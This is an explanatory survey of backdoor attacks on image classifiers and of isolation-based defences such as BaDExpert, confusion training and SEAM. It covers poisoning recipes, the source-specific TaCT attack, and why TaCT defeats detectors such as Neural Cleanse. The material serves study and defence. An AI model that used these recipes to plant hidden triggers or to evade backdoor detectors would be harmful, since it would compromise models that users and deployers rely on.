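# Backdoor attacks that depend on normal class predictions, and how to test isolation-based defences against them

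## How backdoors work and how attacks and defences are scored

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes the classifier return a label the attacker chose in advance when a picture carries a particular mark, called the trigger. On ordinary pictures, the classifier answers normally. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, gave the first demonstration on deep neural networks. They trained a detector for US road signs that read more than 90% of stop signs with a small sticker on them as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on signs without stickers stayed within three percentage points of a clean model's. They also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign, and the model labelled a photograph of it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

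Normal functionality is the part of a backdoored model's behaviour that classifies clean inputs correctly, and backdoor functionality is the part that gives the attacker's chosen output when the trigger is present. Whether a defender can separate them depends on how the backdoor got into the model and what the network learned from it.

Most experiments on this question use two public sets of small images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in 10 classes of animals and vehicles. GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, has photographs of road signs in 43 classes. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% used CIFAR-10 or MNIST, an even easier set of handwritten digits. Only about 20% used ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes.

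### Planting a backdoor through the training data

In data poisoning the attacker changes the examples from which a model learns and leaves the learning program alone. The simplest version on CIFAR-10 goes as follows. The attacker picks a target class t, say "ship", and takes 150 training images of other things: frogs, trucks, cats. Onto each one the attacker stamps the same patch of 3 by 3 pixels, in the bottom right corner, and changes the label to "ship". These 150 images are the payload samples, and they make up 0.3% of the training set. The victim then trains a network as usual, which means adjusting its weights until its outputs match the labels on as many training images as possible, payload samples included. The finished network follows the rule

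f(triggered x) = t for every x

where f is the model and x any image. The true class of x appears nowhere on the right-hand side. A frog with the patch is a ship, and so is a truck with the patch.

The recipe works reliably, and a user who checks only accuracy on clean images can't notice the backdoor. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, poisoned CIFAR-10 with 150 payload samples of this kind. Their model assigned 99.9% of triggered test images to the target class and classified 91.5% of clean images correctly, against 92.0% for a model without poison. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *BaDExpert*, which proposes a defence of the same name, used a different network. It classified 94.1% of clean images correctly with or without the backdoor, and the backdoored version misclassified every triggered image as the attacker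 intended.

This is a single-target attack, because every triggered input goes to one class. In their work on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues used "single target attack" more narrowly, for a model that sends one digit i to one other digit j. They trained models for all 90 such pairs. *CEPA* (2024) uses the more precise terms "all-to-one" for the first kind of attack and "one-to-one" for the second. Gu and colleagues also tried an all-to-all variant, in which the target changes with the true class.

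A trigger need not be a patch. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, blended a second picture, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon, into the whole image:

triggered x = α · k + (1 − α) · x

Here k is the second picture and α is the blend ratio. At α = 0.2, the original image still has 80% of the weight in each pixel, so the cartoon is only faintly visible.

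### Why the network learns a shortcut

Those 150 payload samples are labelled "ship" but show frogs and trucks, so nothing in the content of the pictures predicts the label. The network can lower its training error on them by learning the patch, which is always present. Recognising the patch only takes a check on nine pixels that never change, whereas recognising real ships takes many features because they differ in shape, colour and background. Qi and colleagues describe the result as a separate shortcut rule, meaning that the network in effect learns two tasks that have little to do with each other. They offer this as a heuristic perspective and do not prove it, but a defence designed to remove one task and keep the other relies on it being roughly right.

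*Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image* (2023) searched for the part of an image that a backdoored model uses. For eight attacks whose triggers covered the entire image, that part was about 40% of the image. The paper conjectures that the network never needs to memorise the full trigger because the link between trigger and label is much simpler than the link between a natural object and its label.

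Gu and colleagues found that the first layer of their digit classifier had filters that responded specifically to the trigger. Their road-sign detector had no such filters, but its last convolutional layer contained three groups of neurons that fired if and only if the trigger was present, and the trigger did not affect the other neurons. This is weaker evidence for a separate backdoor than it looks, because neither network followed the single-target rule. The digit classifier was the all-to-all one, and the sign detector assigned triggered signs to a randomly chosen wrong class. A network can evidently have a dedicated detector for the trigger and still need information about what the picture shows to produce the attacker's label.

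Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, worked out a case small enough to solve exactly. There are two classes, each a cloud of Gaussian noise around its own centre. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, shifts those points by a distance α in a fixed direction v, which plays the part of the trigger, and flips their labels. The model is a single neuron,

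f(x) = w · x + (β/2)(u · x)² + c

and the sign of f gives the class. The linear term w · x can do no more than tilt the boundary between the clouds. The squared term can act as a trigger detector, provided that its direction u lines up with v. If u stays frozen at a random direction, it hardly overlaps with v when the inputs have many dimensions, and the trigger strength that the attacker needs grows as π^(−1/2). If u adapts to the data, the requirement grows only as π^(−1/4). An attacker who wants to use 100 times fewer poisoned samples then needs a trigger about 3.2 times as strong, where the frozen model would demand one 10 times as strong. In both cases the loss of clean accuracy is of order π², which is tiny for small π.

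The analysis assumes an ideally aligned u, but when Seddik and Seddik trained every parameter by gradient descent, u still reached 60% to 95% of the greatest possible overlap. Weaker triggers were also enough for networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 when the networks could learn features. The theory explains well why a trigger detector forms so easily. However, its setting has only one source class and one target, so it doesn't show whether the backdoor in a ten-class network also uses the true class.

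Backdoor attacks need less poisoned data when the model learns features, but with enough poison they can also work on a model that doesn't. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested a linear support vector machine, which learns no features of its own, at the very high poisoning rate of 20%. The model put more than 99% of triggered Fashion-MNIST images in the attacker's class and lost 3.3 points of clean accuracy.

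The layers of a network before the last turn an image's pixels into a list of numbers, called the image's latent representation, and the last layer turns that list into a label. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) explains the shortcut as a shift in this representation. The trigger shifts the representation, and a large enough shift moves it into the region that the last layer assigns to t, wherever it started. Other changes to the image can reach the same region, so a backdoored model may also respond to triggers that the attacker never used. The representations of payload samples often form a cluster apart from those of the target class's clean images. Several defences look for this pattern, called latent separation.

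### What the attacker controls and what the defender holds

The attacker assumed so far only poisons data, which requires little knowledge or access. Chen and colleagues studied an attacker who knew neither the architecture of the victim's network nor the rest of its training data, and who could add only a few samples. Against a face recognition system with about 600,000 training images, 57 poisoned photographs were enough for a success rate above 90%, with a pair of purple sunglasses as the trigger. The defender is in a comparatively good position because they have the training set that contains the poisoned samples. They can search it for suspicious images, change how the network trains, or discard part of the data and retrain.

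In the other threat model, the attacker supplies a finished model. Gu and colleagues considered a user who pays somebody else to train a network, or downloads one. The supplier may poison data, alter the training procedure or set the weights by hand. The user's only check is to measure accuracy on some clean images and reject a model that falls short. Xie and colleagues use the same threat model. Their defender has the model's weights and a small clean set (2,000 images in the main CIFAR-10 experiments), but does not know how the model was made, what the trigger is, or whether there is a backdoor at all. Abad and colleagues call such a trusted clean set a standard assumption in the literature, and nearly 60% of the defences in their review operate on models after training.

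The two situations overlap, which matters for testing. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Learning*, point out that someone who supplies a model can also use an attack designed for poisoned data, since they can poison the data themselves. A defender with a downloaded model therefore has to consider every published poisoning attack as well as tampering with the weights. Likewise, someone who trained on suspect data can use a defence meant for finished models, as long as they have some images they trust. A defender who can only send inputs to a remote service and read the answers cannot change the weights, so they cannot use any defence that needs to retrain the model.

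### Scoring the attack and the detector

A backdoored model is scored on two measures. Clean accuracy (CA) is the share of clean test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that it gives the attacker's intended label. For a single-target attack, Xie and colleagues leave out images that already belong to the target class, because labelling them correctly would count as a success even without a backdoor. When the target class is "ship", this leaves 9,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images to carry the trigger. If the model labels 8,910 of them "ship", the ASR is 99%.

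Many defences add a detector, which gives each image a suspicion score and rejects images that score above a threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of triggered images that the detector rejects, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean images that it rejects. Suppose four triggered images score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, and five clean images score 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector rejects three of the four triggered images and one of the five clean ones, so the TPR is 75% and the FPR is 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 raises the TPR to 100% and the FPR to 40%.

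AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one. The nine images above make 20 pairs of one triggered and one clean image. The triggered image has the higher score in 18 of them, so the AUROC is 90%. Random guessing gives 50%, and a detector below 50% tends to score clean inputs as more suspicious than triggered ones.

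A high AUROC can mislead because a deployed detector has to run at one threshold, usually one with a low FPR. For example, two detectors can both have an AUROC of 95% but perform very differently at an FPR of 1%. If the first ranks 95% of triggered inputs above every clean input and the other 5% below them all, it catches 95% of attacks at that FPR. If the second ranks 5% of clean inputs above every triggered input and the other 95% below them all, it catches no attacks.

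Besides AUROC, Xie and colleagues report ASR and CA with the detector in place, at a threshold that gives an FPR of 1%. This lets them compare the detector directly with defences that repair the model and reject no inputs. An attack succeeds only if the model returns the target label and the detector accepts the input, and a rejected clean image counts as an error. In the CIFAR-10 example, a detector that rejects 90% of the 8,910 successful attacks leaves 891, and the ASR drops from 99% to 9.9%. Following earlier work, Xie and colleagues call a defence successful when the remaining ASR is under 20%. This standard is lenient, because an attacker who can try repeatedly would need only about five attempts, on average, to get past a defence with an ASR just under 20%.

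## What isolation-based defences do and what they assume

Isolation-based defences assume that a backdoor is a shortcut that has little to do with the rest of the network, and they try to separate the two. They do this mainly by erasure, which is training that makes a model lose its normal functionality. Whatever still works afterwards should be the backdoor, so the defender doesn't have to guess what the trigger looks like. Defences that reconstruct the trigger rely on such a guess, and in tests by Xie and colleagues, two of them removed backdoors that used small patches but failed against SIG, whose trigger is a faint wave pattern over the entire image.

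### Building a backdoor expert

BaDExpert, from 2023, follows the idea most directly. It starts from a finished model M and a small set of clean images. The result is a second model B, called the backdoor expert, which should respond only to triggered inputs. The procedure has four steps:

1. Copy M. The copy will become B, and M itself stays as it was.
2. Draw a random batch of clean images and shift each label to the next class in the list, y′ = (y + 1) mod C, where C is the number of classes. On CIFAR-10 a frog becomes a "horse", and a truck, which is the last class, becomes an "airplane".
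3. Change B's weights slightly, so that its outputs move towards the wrong labels.
4. Repeat until B has trained on each clean image once.

With 2,000 images in batches of 128, this takes only 16 updates. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, is 0.0001 in the main experiments.

The mislabelled images contradict almost everything M learned about frogs and trucks, but none of them carries the trigger, so they don't contradict the rule "patch means ship". Xie and colleagues tried the procedure on models with 12 different backdoors on CIFAR-10. At a low learning rate, the copy's clean accuracy always fell by about 50 percentage points and its ASR hardly changed. They saw the same pattern on GTSRB and ImageNet, and with a different network architecture.

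The choice of wrong labels matters little. Xie and colleagues also tried random wrong labels and soft labels that gave some weight to every class except the true one. Both left the backdoor in place and worked about as well for detection as shifting each label to the next class. The researchers kept the shift because it made the other settings easier to choose.

### Turning the expert into a detector

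An ideal expert would have two properties. Whenever a triggered image makes M return the target class, B would return it too, and whenever M classifies a clean image correctly, B would get it wrong. The defender could then use a hard agreement rule:

reject x if B(x) = M(x)

For example, M labels a clean image of a frog "frog" and B labels it "horse", so the system accepts the image. When the patch is added, both models label the image "ship", so the system rejects it.

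A real expert is not that good. If its clean accuracy drops from 94% to 44%, it still agrees with M on more than four in ten clean images, and the hard rule would reject all of them. BaDExpert therefore uses B's confidence, meaning the probability that B assigns to a class. The soft rule is

reject x if Conf_B(M(x) | x) ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold. An expert that still answers "frog" for a clean frog may do so with much less confidence than it has in "ship" for a triggered one, and the soft rule can use this difference. Against the blended-cartoon attack of Chen and colleagues, known as Blend, the expert alone reached an AUROC of 96.8% with this rule.

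The full defence adds an auxiliary model, M′, which is another copy of M that the defender fine-tunes on the same clean images with their correct labels. Training lasts ten epochs (passes over the data) at a much higher learning rate, starting at 0.1 on CIFAR-10. The clean accuracy of M′ falls to nearly zero in the first epoch or two and then recovers to about 80%, while its backdoor becomes weaker. M′ therefore has the opposite profile to the expert. Its modest accuracy does no harm because the system uses M′ and the expert only for scoring, and always either returns M's label or rejects the input.

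Write ỹ for M's prediction on x. The basic score divides the confidence of the auxiliary model by that of the expert:

Score(x) = Conf_M′(ỹ | x) / Conf_B(ỹ | x)

The detector rejects inputs with low scores. Suppose M correctly labels a clean image of a frog, and M′ gives that label a confidence of 0.8 while B gives it 0.1. The score is 0.8/0.1 = 8. If M labels a frog image containing the trigger as "ship", and M′ gives that label a confidence of 0.1 while B gives it 0.95, the score is 0.1/0.95, or about 0.11.

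There is a statistical reason for taking a ratio. By a classical result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a threshold on the likelihood ratio is the best possible test between two hypotheses. The lemma would apply here if the confidences of M′ and B were the true likelihoods of the label for clean and triggered inputs. Nothing guarantees this for fine-tuned networks, so the implementation uses a modified score:

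Score(x) = min{ Conf_M′ / (γ · Conf_B), (1 − Conf_B) / (γ − Conf_M′)⁺ }

Here γ is 0.5, both confidences refer to ỹ, and the superscript plus replaces a zero or negative denominator with a tiny positive number. The second term helps when fine-tuning has only partly removed the backdoor from M′. For example, a triggered input might have a confidence of 0.99 from B and 0.4 from M′, and a low-confidence clean input might have 0.5 from B and 0.2 from M′. The simple ratio is about 0.4 for both. The modified score is 0.1 for the triggered input and 0.8 for the clean one, so a threshold can separate them.

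To set the threshold, a defender can score their own clean images and choose the value that would reject the lowest 1%.

### How well BaDExpert does on ordinary attacks

Xie and colleagues tested the full detector against 12 attacks on CIFAR-10. Nine plant the backdoor during training and three modify a finished model. The mean AUROC was 99.0%, and the lowest for any attack was 96.1%. The best of four competing detectors averaged 83.5%. At a false positive rate of 1%, the mean ASR fell from 97.2% to 5.1%, while mean clean accuracy fell from 93.2% to 92.3%. Across seven attacks on GTSRB, the mean ASR after defence was 2.0%.

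These averages include some weaker results. The Dynamic attack, which generates a different trigger for each image, still had an ASR of 16.3%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points over three runs. That counts as a success by the 20% standard, but by less than one standard deviation. The number of clean images also matters. Against Blend, the AUROC was 99.2% with 2,000 images, 91.2% with 200 and only 72.9% with 100. The simple patch attack was much easier to detect, with an AUROC of 99.9% even with 100 images.

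BaDExpert's AUROC can come largely from its auxiliary model, M′, so a high value is not direct evidence that erasure isolated the backdoor. Xie and colleagues replaced M′ with models repaired by other defences and measured the AUROC with and without the expert. Neural Attention Distillation, which fine-tunes a model and then uses it to teach the original, reached 97.0% alone and 98.8% with the expert. Fine-Pruning, which removes neurons that are inactive on clean images, averaged 58.6% alone, close to chance, and 96.3% with the expert. This much larger gain is good evidence that the expert carries useful information about ordinary backdoors.

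At high learning rates, however, the detector can evidently do well even when the expert neither classifies clean inputs correctly nor responds to the trigger. At 0.001, erasure can bring the expert's clean accuracy and ASR to about zero, yet the complete detector still had an AUROC of 99.9% against the patch and 95.2% against Blend. At 0.005, its AUROC was still above 90% against both. Checking whether the backdoor survived erasure therefore requires measuring the expert's own ASR.

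### Finding poisoned samples in the training data

A defender who holds the suspect training set can also use erasure to find the payload samples and delete them before training the final model. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) proposed a method for this, called confusion training, in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*. Earlier detectors trained a model on the poisoned data in the usual way and then looked for traces of the attack, such as latent separation. Qi and colleagues argued that this fails to use the defender's main advantage, which is that the attacker cannot interfere once the defender has the data. The defender can therefore train a deliberately bad model if that makes the poison easier to detect.

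Confusion training begins with a model trained normally on the suspect data, so it has both functions. Each further update then uses two batches. One comes from the suspect training set, with its labels as given. The other comes from a small trusted clean set, with random wrong labels. The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

loss = [ ℓ(suspect batch) + (λ − 1) · ℓ(mislabelled clean batch) ] / λ

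where ℓ is the usual classification loss. The factor λ − 1 is greater than 1, so the mislabelled batch has more weight. For a clean frog in the suspect set, the two batches pull in opposite directions. One update teaches the model that frogs are frogs, and the heavier term teaches it that they are something else. For a frog with the patch and the label "ship", no such conflict arises over the patch, since the trusted images don't contain it. After enough updates, the model should fit the payload samples and fail on most clean ones. The defender then removes every training sample whose label matches the model's prediction. In a normal model such a match would be a sign of health, but here it is a reason for suspicion.

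The wrong labels change at every update, because a deep network would otherwise memorise them and then fit the entire suspect set too. They also exclude the true class, which pushes the model's accuracy on clean images below random guessing and so reduces false alarms. The trusted images don't need human labels, because the initial model can label them accurately enough.

Qi and colleagues also run the procedure in several rounds and discard the samples with the highest loss after each one. Suppose the set starts with 150 payload samples among 50,000 images. If a round discards 25,000 images, all of them clean, the share of poison doubles from 0.3% to 0.6%. The next round has stronger backdoor evidence and weaker normal evidence to train on. Finally, a clustering step picks out the likely target class, so the defender doesn't have to remove samples from classes that show no sign of an attack.

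On CIFAR-10, confusion training found 96.5% to 100% of the payload samples in eight ordinary attacks and flagged at most 1.8% of the clean samples. On GTSRB, it found at least 99.2% in six attacks. Its false positives do less harm than those of a detector that runs on live inputs. With 150 payload samples in the CIFAR-10 training set, a false positive rate of 1% removes about 500 of the nearly 50,000 clean images, and no user has an input rejected. On a data set without poison, the method still discarded 2.2% of the images.

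Confusion training assumes less about the backdoor than BaDExpert does. BaDExpert trains only on mislabelled clean images, so the backdoor has to survive in the weights without poisoned samples to reinforce it. In confusion training, the payload samples stay in the training set, so the model keeps learning the link between trigger and target. The existing backdoor need not be robust, as long as the network can keep fitting it while failing to recognise ordinary classes. However, the defender needs the poisoned data to use confusion training.

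*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) also isolates training samples, but it separates the two functions by when the network learns them and needs no erasure. It relies on the observation that a network usually fits payload samples faster than clean ones, as one would expect of a shortcut. Early in training, whenever a sample's loss falls below a set level, the next update raises it again. The loss on payload samples falls so quickly that they still end up with the lowest losses, and the defender sets aside a small share of the training set with the lowest values. Training then continues as usual on the remaining samples but increases the loss on the isolated ones, so the network unlearns the link between trigger and target.

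This defence doesn't have to find all the poisoned samples. Qi and colleagues note that some defences can suppress the backdoor during training with only a portion of them. But most of the samples the defence isolates must be poisoned, which depends on the backdoor being easier to learn than the normal classes. A backdoor that the network learned only after it could recognise normal classes, such as frogs and trucks, would not stand out early in training.

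### Repairing the model instead of exposing the backdoor

Reconstructive Neuron Pruning, from 2023, isolates neurons. It first erases normal functionality by raising the loss on a small set of correctly labelled clean images, which has much the same effect as training on wrong labels. It then freezes the damaged weights and attaches an adjustable factor between 0 and 1 to each filter, a group of weights that detects one pattern in the image. Next it trains only these factors to make the network classify the clean images correctly again. The factors fall towards zero for filters that hinder this recovery, and the method treats those filters as backdoor filters and prunes them. It therefore works only if the backdoor survives the first stage and the filters responsible for it are different from those that do the normal work.

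Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Amnesia*, use mislabelled data to destroy both functions and then bring only one of them back. Their method, SEAM, relies on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose an old task abruptly when it trains on a new one. It has two stages:

1. Forgetting. Train the model on a few clean images with random wrong labels until its accuracy falls below a threshold, which is 20% for ten classes.
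2. Recovery. Train the same model on other clean images with correct labels until it reaches 97% of its original accuracy.

In the main experiments, the forgetting set was 0.1% of the size of the training data (50 images on CIFAR-10) and the recovery set was 10% (5,000 images).

SEAM was effective against ordinary backdoors. Zhu and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with four network architectures and two attacks. One uses reflections in the image as the trigger, and the other joins a small trigger-recognition network to the victim model. The ASR fell from about 100% to between 1.2% and 3.7%, and clean accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in every case. They also ran it on models from TrojAI, a US government competition in backdoor detection, with clean data amounting to only 0.1% of the training set. Their measure there was fidelity, defined as

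fidelity = (CA after repair − ASR after repair) / CA before repair

In the third round of the competition SEAM averaged about 90%, against 71% for Fine-Pruning.

To explain these results, Zhu and colleagues approximate the network by a model that is linear in its weights. Let φ(x) be the gradient of the network's output with respect to the weights at input x. Training on the forgetting images X_F then changes the outputs on any set of inputs X by a total of

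Δ(X) = ‖ φ(X) φ(X_F)ᵀ [ φ(X_F) φ(X_F)ᵀ + μI ]⁻¹ r ‖²

where μ is a small constant and I is the identity matrix. The vector r is the difference between the labels used for forgetting and the model's current outputs. With correct labels r is close to zero, because a trained model already gets nearly all of them right. This explains why gentle fine-tuning on clean data often leaves a backdoor in place. With wrong labels r is as large as it can be. The proof for several classes is weaker than the claim that random wrong labels maximise forgetting, since it shows only that upper and lower bounds on Δ grow with the size of r. It does not say whether clean or triggered inputs will change more.

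SEAM assumes separability in its recovery stage. In the same approximation, training on clean images restores the outputs for inputs with similar representations. Zhu and colleagues argue that other clean images have similar representations and triggered images do not, so the normal function returns without the backdoor. The claim about triggered images is an assumption about the attack. An image of a frog with a trigger added still mostly shows a frog, and its representation may or may not be far from that of a clean frog image.

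SEAM also disables the backdoor without deleting it completely. Zhu and colleagues compared a network's layers before and after forgetting and found that the early layers changed little, while those near the output changed most. The early layers can therefore still hold features that respond to the trigger. Fine-tuning on new data brought the ASR back to at least 89% when more than 4% of that data carried the trigger.

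### Why the backdoor survived mislabelling in one case and not in the other

BaDExpert and SEAM both train a backdoored model on mislabelled clean images, but they report opposite effects. BaDExpert found that the backdoor survived. SEAM took a CIFAR-10 model with 92% clean accuracy and a 99% attack success rate (ASR) and retrained it for one epoch on 1,000 clean images, with 100 mislabelled in the first run, 200 in the second and so on up to all 1,000. As the number of wrong labels rose, accuracy and ASR both fell to almost zero, with ASR falling slightly faster.

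Xie and colleagues suggest that the learning rate may explain the difference. Their own experts kept the backdoor at a rate of 0.0001 and lost both functions at 0.001. Zhu and colleagues give no learning rate for the forgetting step, so this is hard to check directly, but the number of updates supports it. One epoch over 1,000 images in batches of 256 takes only four updates, compared with 16 for BaDExpert. For accuracy to fall from 92% to almost zero in four updates, each update must have changed the model a lot.

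A high learning rate explains why both functions disappeared, but it doesn't explain why the backdoor disappeared first. In the experiments by Xie and colleagues, the backdoor generally disappeared after normal functionality. The two studies also used different triggers, and Zhu and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training set, far more than most of the poisoning attacks in the BaDExpert tests. Architecture is a less likely cause because both studies tested a VGG-16 network, and Xie and colleagues saw the backdoor outlast normal functionality in theirs, at least for Blend.

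SEAM's theory makes the order of events more puzzling. The formula for Δ(X) contains the product φ(X) φ(X_F)ᵀ, which measures how much the inputs X have in common with the clean images used for forgetting. SEAM's explanation of recovery depends on triggered images having little in common with clean ones. If that is true, the forgetting stage should also affect triggered images less than clean ones. Xie and colleagues observed this, but Zhu and colleagues found the reverse. The formula is an approximation that holds best for small changes to the weights, so it may poorly describe an update large enough to destroy a model's accuracy.

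Mislabelled training therefore isolates a backdoor only within a range of settings. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can measure clean accuracy but not the ASR, so they have to choose those settings without knowing whether the backdoor has survived. Xie and colleagues suggest a learning rate small enough that clean accuracy drops only to about 40%. This is a reasonable rule for the attacks they tested, but reaching 40% does not confirm that the backdoor is still there.

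### The shared assumption and the argument for it

BaDExpert, confusion training, Reconstructive Neuron Pruning and Anti-Backdoor Learning all assume that normal functionality can be removed or bypassed while the backdoor stays intact. The first three remove it, and Anti-Backdoor Learning bypasses it by catching the backdoor before the network has learned to classify clean images well. SEAM assumes that normal functionality can be restored without restoring the backdoor. A backdoor that uses the same parts of the network as normal classification might disappear during erasure, leaving the expert with nothing to detect, or it might return with normal functionality during recovery.

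Xie and colleagues justify the assumption by arguing that networks forget clean samples faster than poisoned ones. They take this from the theoretical analysis of confusion training, which covers an overparameterised linear model, meaning one with more weights than training samples.

A small example gives the intuition. Suppose a linear model computes a score w · x for the class "ship", and the trigger adds a fixed vector v to the input. The score of a triggered image is then

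w · (x + v) = w · x + w · v

The first part, w · x, comes from the content of the picture, and the second, w · v, comes from the trigger. An update on a mislabelled clean image z changes w by a multiple of z. This changes the first part in proportion to z · x, which is large when the two images share features. It changes the second part in proportion to z · v, which is close to zero when clean images contain nothing like the trigger. Mislabelling can therefore disrupt the scores of ordinary pictures while leaving w · v almost unchanged. If w · v is large enough, the model still classifies the triggered image as "ship".

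The argument has several gaps when applied to a real network. In a deep model, clean and triggered images pass through many of the same weights, so an update on a clean image can also disturb the response to the trigger. This happened at a learning rate of 0.001, where the model lost both functions. The theoretical result also concerns training on poisoned data, as in confusion training, whereas BaDExpert fine-tunes without any poisoned samples to maintain the backdoor, so its support is mainly empirical. The pattern appeared in all 12 ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10, which is strong evidence for attacks like those.

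The example also assumes a particular kind of backdoor, in which the term w · v pushes every triggered image towards "ship" by the same amount, whatever the image shows. The attack can therefore still work after the model loses its ability to recognise frogs. A fixed push towards one class is not enough if the attacker wants the trigger to affect only frogs, or to turn frogs into one class and trucks into another. The output must then also depend on what the image shows, which is the information that erasure is meant to remove.

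## TaCT: a trigger that works only on chosen classes

The targeted contamination attack (TaCT) plants a trigger that changes the model's predictions for inputs from some classes but not others. Tang, Wang and colleagues designed the attack in *Demon in the Variant* (2019, published at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2021) and tested it against four existing detectors. Their attacker only poisons the training data.

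### The experiment that led to the attack

Tang and colleagues began with an ordinary backdoor and asked how many classes the payload samples must come from before the trigger works on every class. In the smallest case, on GTSRB, they took 200 images (about 0.5% of the training set) from one source class, pasted a small box onto each and changed the labels to the target class. No images from other classes carried the box during training, but the model still classified 54.6% of triggered images from all classes as the target, and 99.6% of those from the source class, averaged over five runs.

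Increasing the number of images from the same class to 2,000 raised the share across all classes only to 67.1%. The share reached 95.8% when the 2,000 images came from ten classes.

The researchers also pasted the box onto random images that belonged to none of the 43 classes. Even the model with 200 payload samples from a single class classified 98.7% of these as the target class, so the box was enough on its own when the image contained no road sign. Tang and colleagues call this trigger dominance, meaning that the trigger largely determines an image's latent representation. In a two-dimensional plot of the representations, triggered images from two source classes partly overlapped, while both groups lay apart from the target class's clean images.

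The box outweighs the picture's content only to a degree, though. The model with 200 payload samples classified more than 40% of triggered images as something other than the target.

### What cover samples change

TaCT uses this competition between trigger and content. The attacker picks one or more source classes, say stop signs, and a target, say a speed limit. Payload samples are stop signs that carry the box and the label "speed limit". The attacker then adds cover samples, which are signs from other classes, such as yield signs, that carry the same box and keep their true labels. The finished model should follow the rule

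f(triggered x) = t, if y(x) is in S

f(triggered x) = y(x), otherwise

where y(x) is the true class of x, S is the set of source classes and t is the target. Unlike the rule for an ordinary single-target attack, this one contains y(x), so the correct output depends on the true class.

Without cover samples, the model could learn the simple rule "box means speed limit", which fits every payload sample even if all of them are stop signs. Training on cover samples penalises this rule because it misclassifies all of them.

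TaCT needs very few cover samples to restrict the trigger mostly to the source class. Tang and colleagues kept the payload samples at 2% of the GTSRB training set, all from one class, and varied the number of cover samples. With 0.1% cover samples, or about 39 images, the model classified 97.0% of triggered source-class images as the target and misclassified 12.1% of triggered images from other classes. With similar numbers of payload samples and no cover samples, about 60% of triggered images from all classes had been classified as the target. Misclassification outside the source class fell to 4.8% at 0.6% cover samples and changed little after that. At 1%, it was 4.7%, with 98.0% success on the source class. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 96.0% and 96.9%, compared with 96.4% for a model without a backdoor.

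The attack also worked on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and MegaFace, a face recognition dataset with more than 600,000 identities. With the box trigger, its success rate on the source class was about 98% on all of them. One of the other three triggers had a lower success rate, 81% to 85%.

Before TaCT, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) noted in *STRIP* that an attacker who wants a source-specific trigger must also add triggered images from other classes, with their correct labels. They built such a backdoor on CIFAR-10, with seven source classes and "horse" as the target. The attack succeeded on 98.2% of triggered images from the source classes, but the model also classified 19.7% of triggered ship images and 12.4% of triggered truck images as horses. Tang and colleagues added a systematic study of how many of these cover samples the attack needs and which detectors it defeats.

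### How much of the backdoor depends on the class

Tang and colleagues argue that TaCT can deeply fuse the trigger's features with those that classify normal images. The rule does not require this. A classifier's last layer gives each class a score, and the model returns the class with the highest one. Suppose the box adds 6 to the score for "speed limit" and subtracts 6 from the score for "stop", on every image:

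| Image | Stop | Yield | Speed limit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 10 | 0 | 0 | Stop |
| Stop sign with box | 4 | 0 | 6 | Speed limit |
| Yield sign | 0 | 10 | 0 | Yield |
| Yield sign with box | −6 | 10 | 6 | Yield |
| Box on a picture with no sign | −6 | 0 | 6 | Speed limit |

This model follows TaCT's rule perfectly, but it responds to the box in the same way in every image. The true class matters only at the last step, when the scores are compared. A different network might have a feature that responds only when a box and a stop sign appear together, and it would give the same outputs as this model on stop and yield signs. A high attack success rate on the source class and few errors elsewhere therefore show that the output depends on the class, but they can't show where in the network this dependence arises.

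The direct evidence for fusion is a plot of the target class's representations, in which the payload samples and clean images form separate groups without cover samples but mix when cover samples are added. But the plot shows only two of the representation's hundreds of dimensions, and groups that overlap in those two may be far apart in others. In fact, SCAn, the defence that Tang and colleagues propose in the same paper, works by finding a plane that divides the two groups. In later tests on CIFAR-10, TaCT's payload samples still formed a separate cluster.

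### Why four detectors failed

For their main tests on GTSRB, Tang and colleagues used 800 payload samples from one class and 400 cover samples from two others. They chose detectors that work in different ways, and each had trouble with TaCT for a different reason.

**Neural Cleanse** tries to reconstruct the trigger. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, search for the smallest pattern that sends images of every other class to a given label, and repeat the search for each label. If δ(i) is the size of that pattern for label i, an ordinary backdoor with target t gives

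δ(t) ≤ size of the trigger ≪ δ(i) for every other label i

because the attacker's own trigger already does the job for t. The method flags a label whose pattern is unusually small. Under TaCT, the box does the job for stop signs only. A pattern that turns all the other signs into speed limits as well has to be much larger, and δ(t) no longer stands out.

Tang and colleagues trained 1,376 models, covering every possible target class with 32 triggers each. Neural Cleanse flagged 3,185 labels, of which 89 (2.8%, its precision) were real targets. Picking labels at random would give a precision of 2.3%, because one label in 43 is a target. Neural Cleanse flagged 6.5% of the real targets (its recall) and 5.4% of the normal labels, so a real target was hardly more likely to be flagged than a normal label.

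A further experiment supports this explanation. Tang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on five models whose triggers worked on different shares of all images. The pattern it found shrank as the share grew, and became unusually small once the trigger worked on about half of all images.

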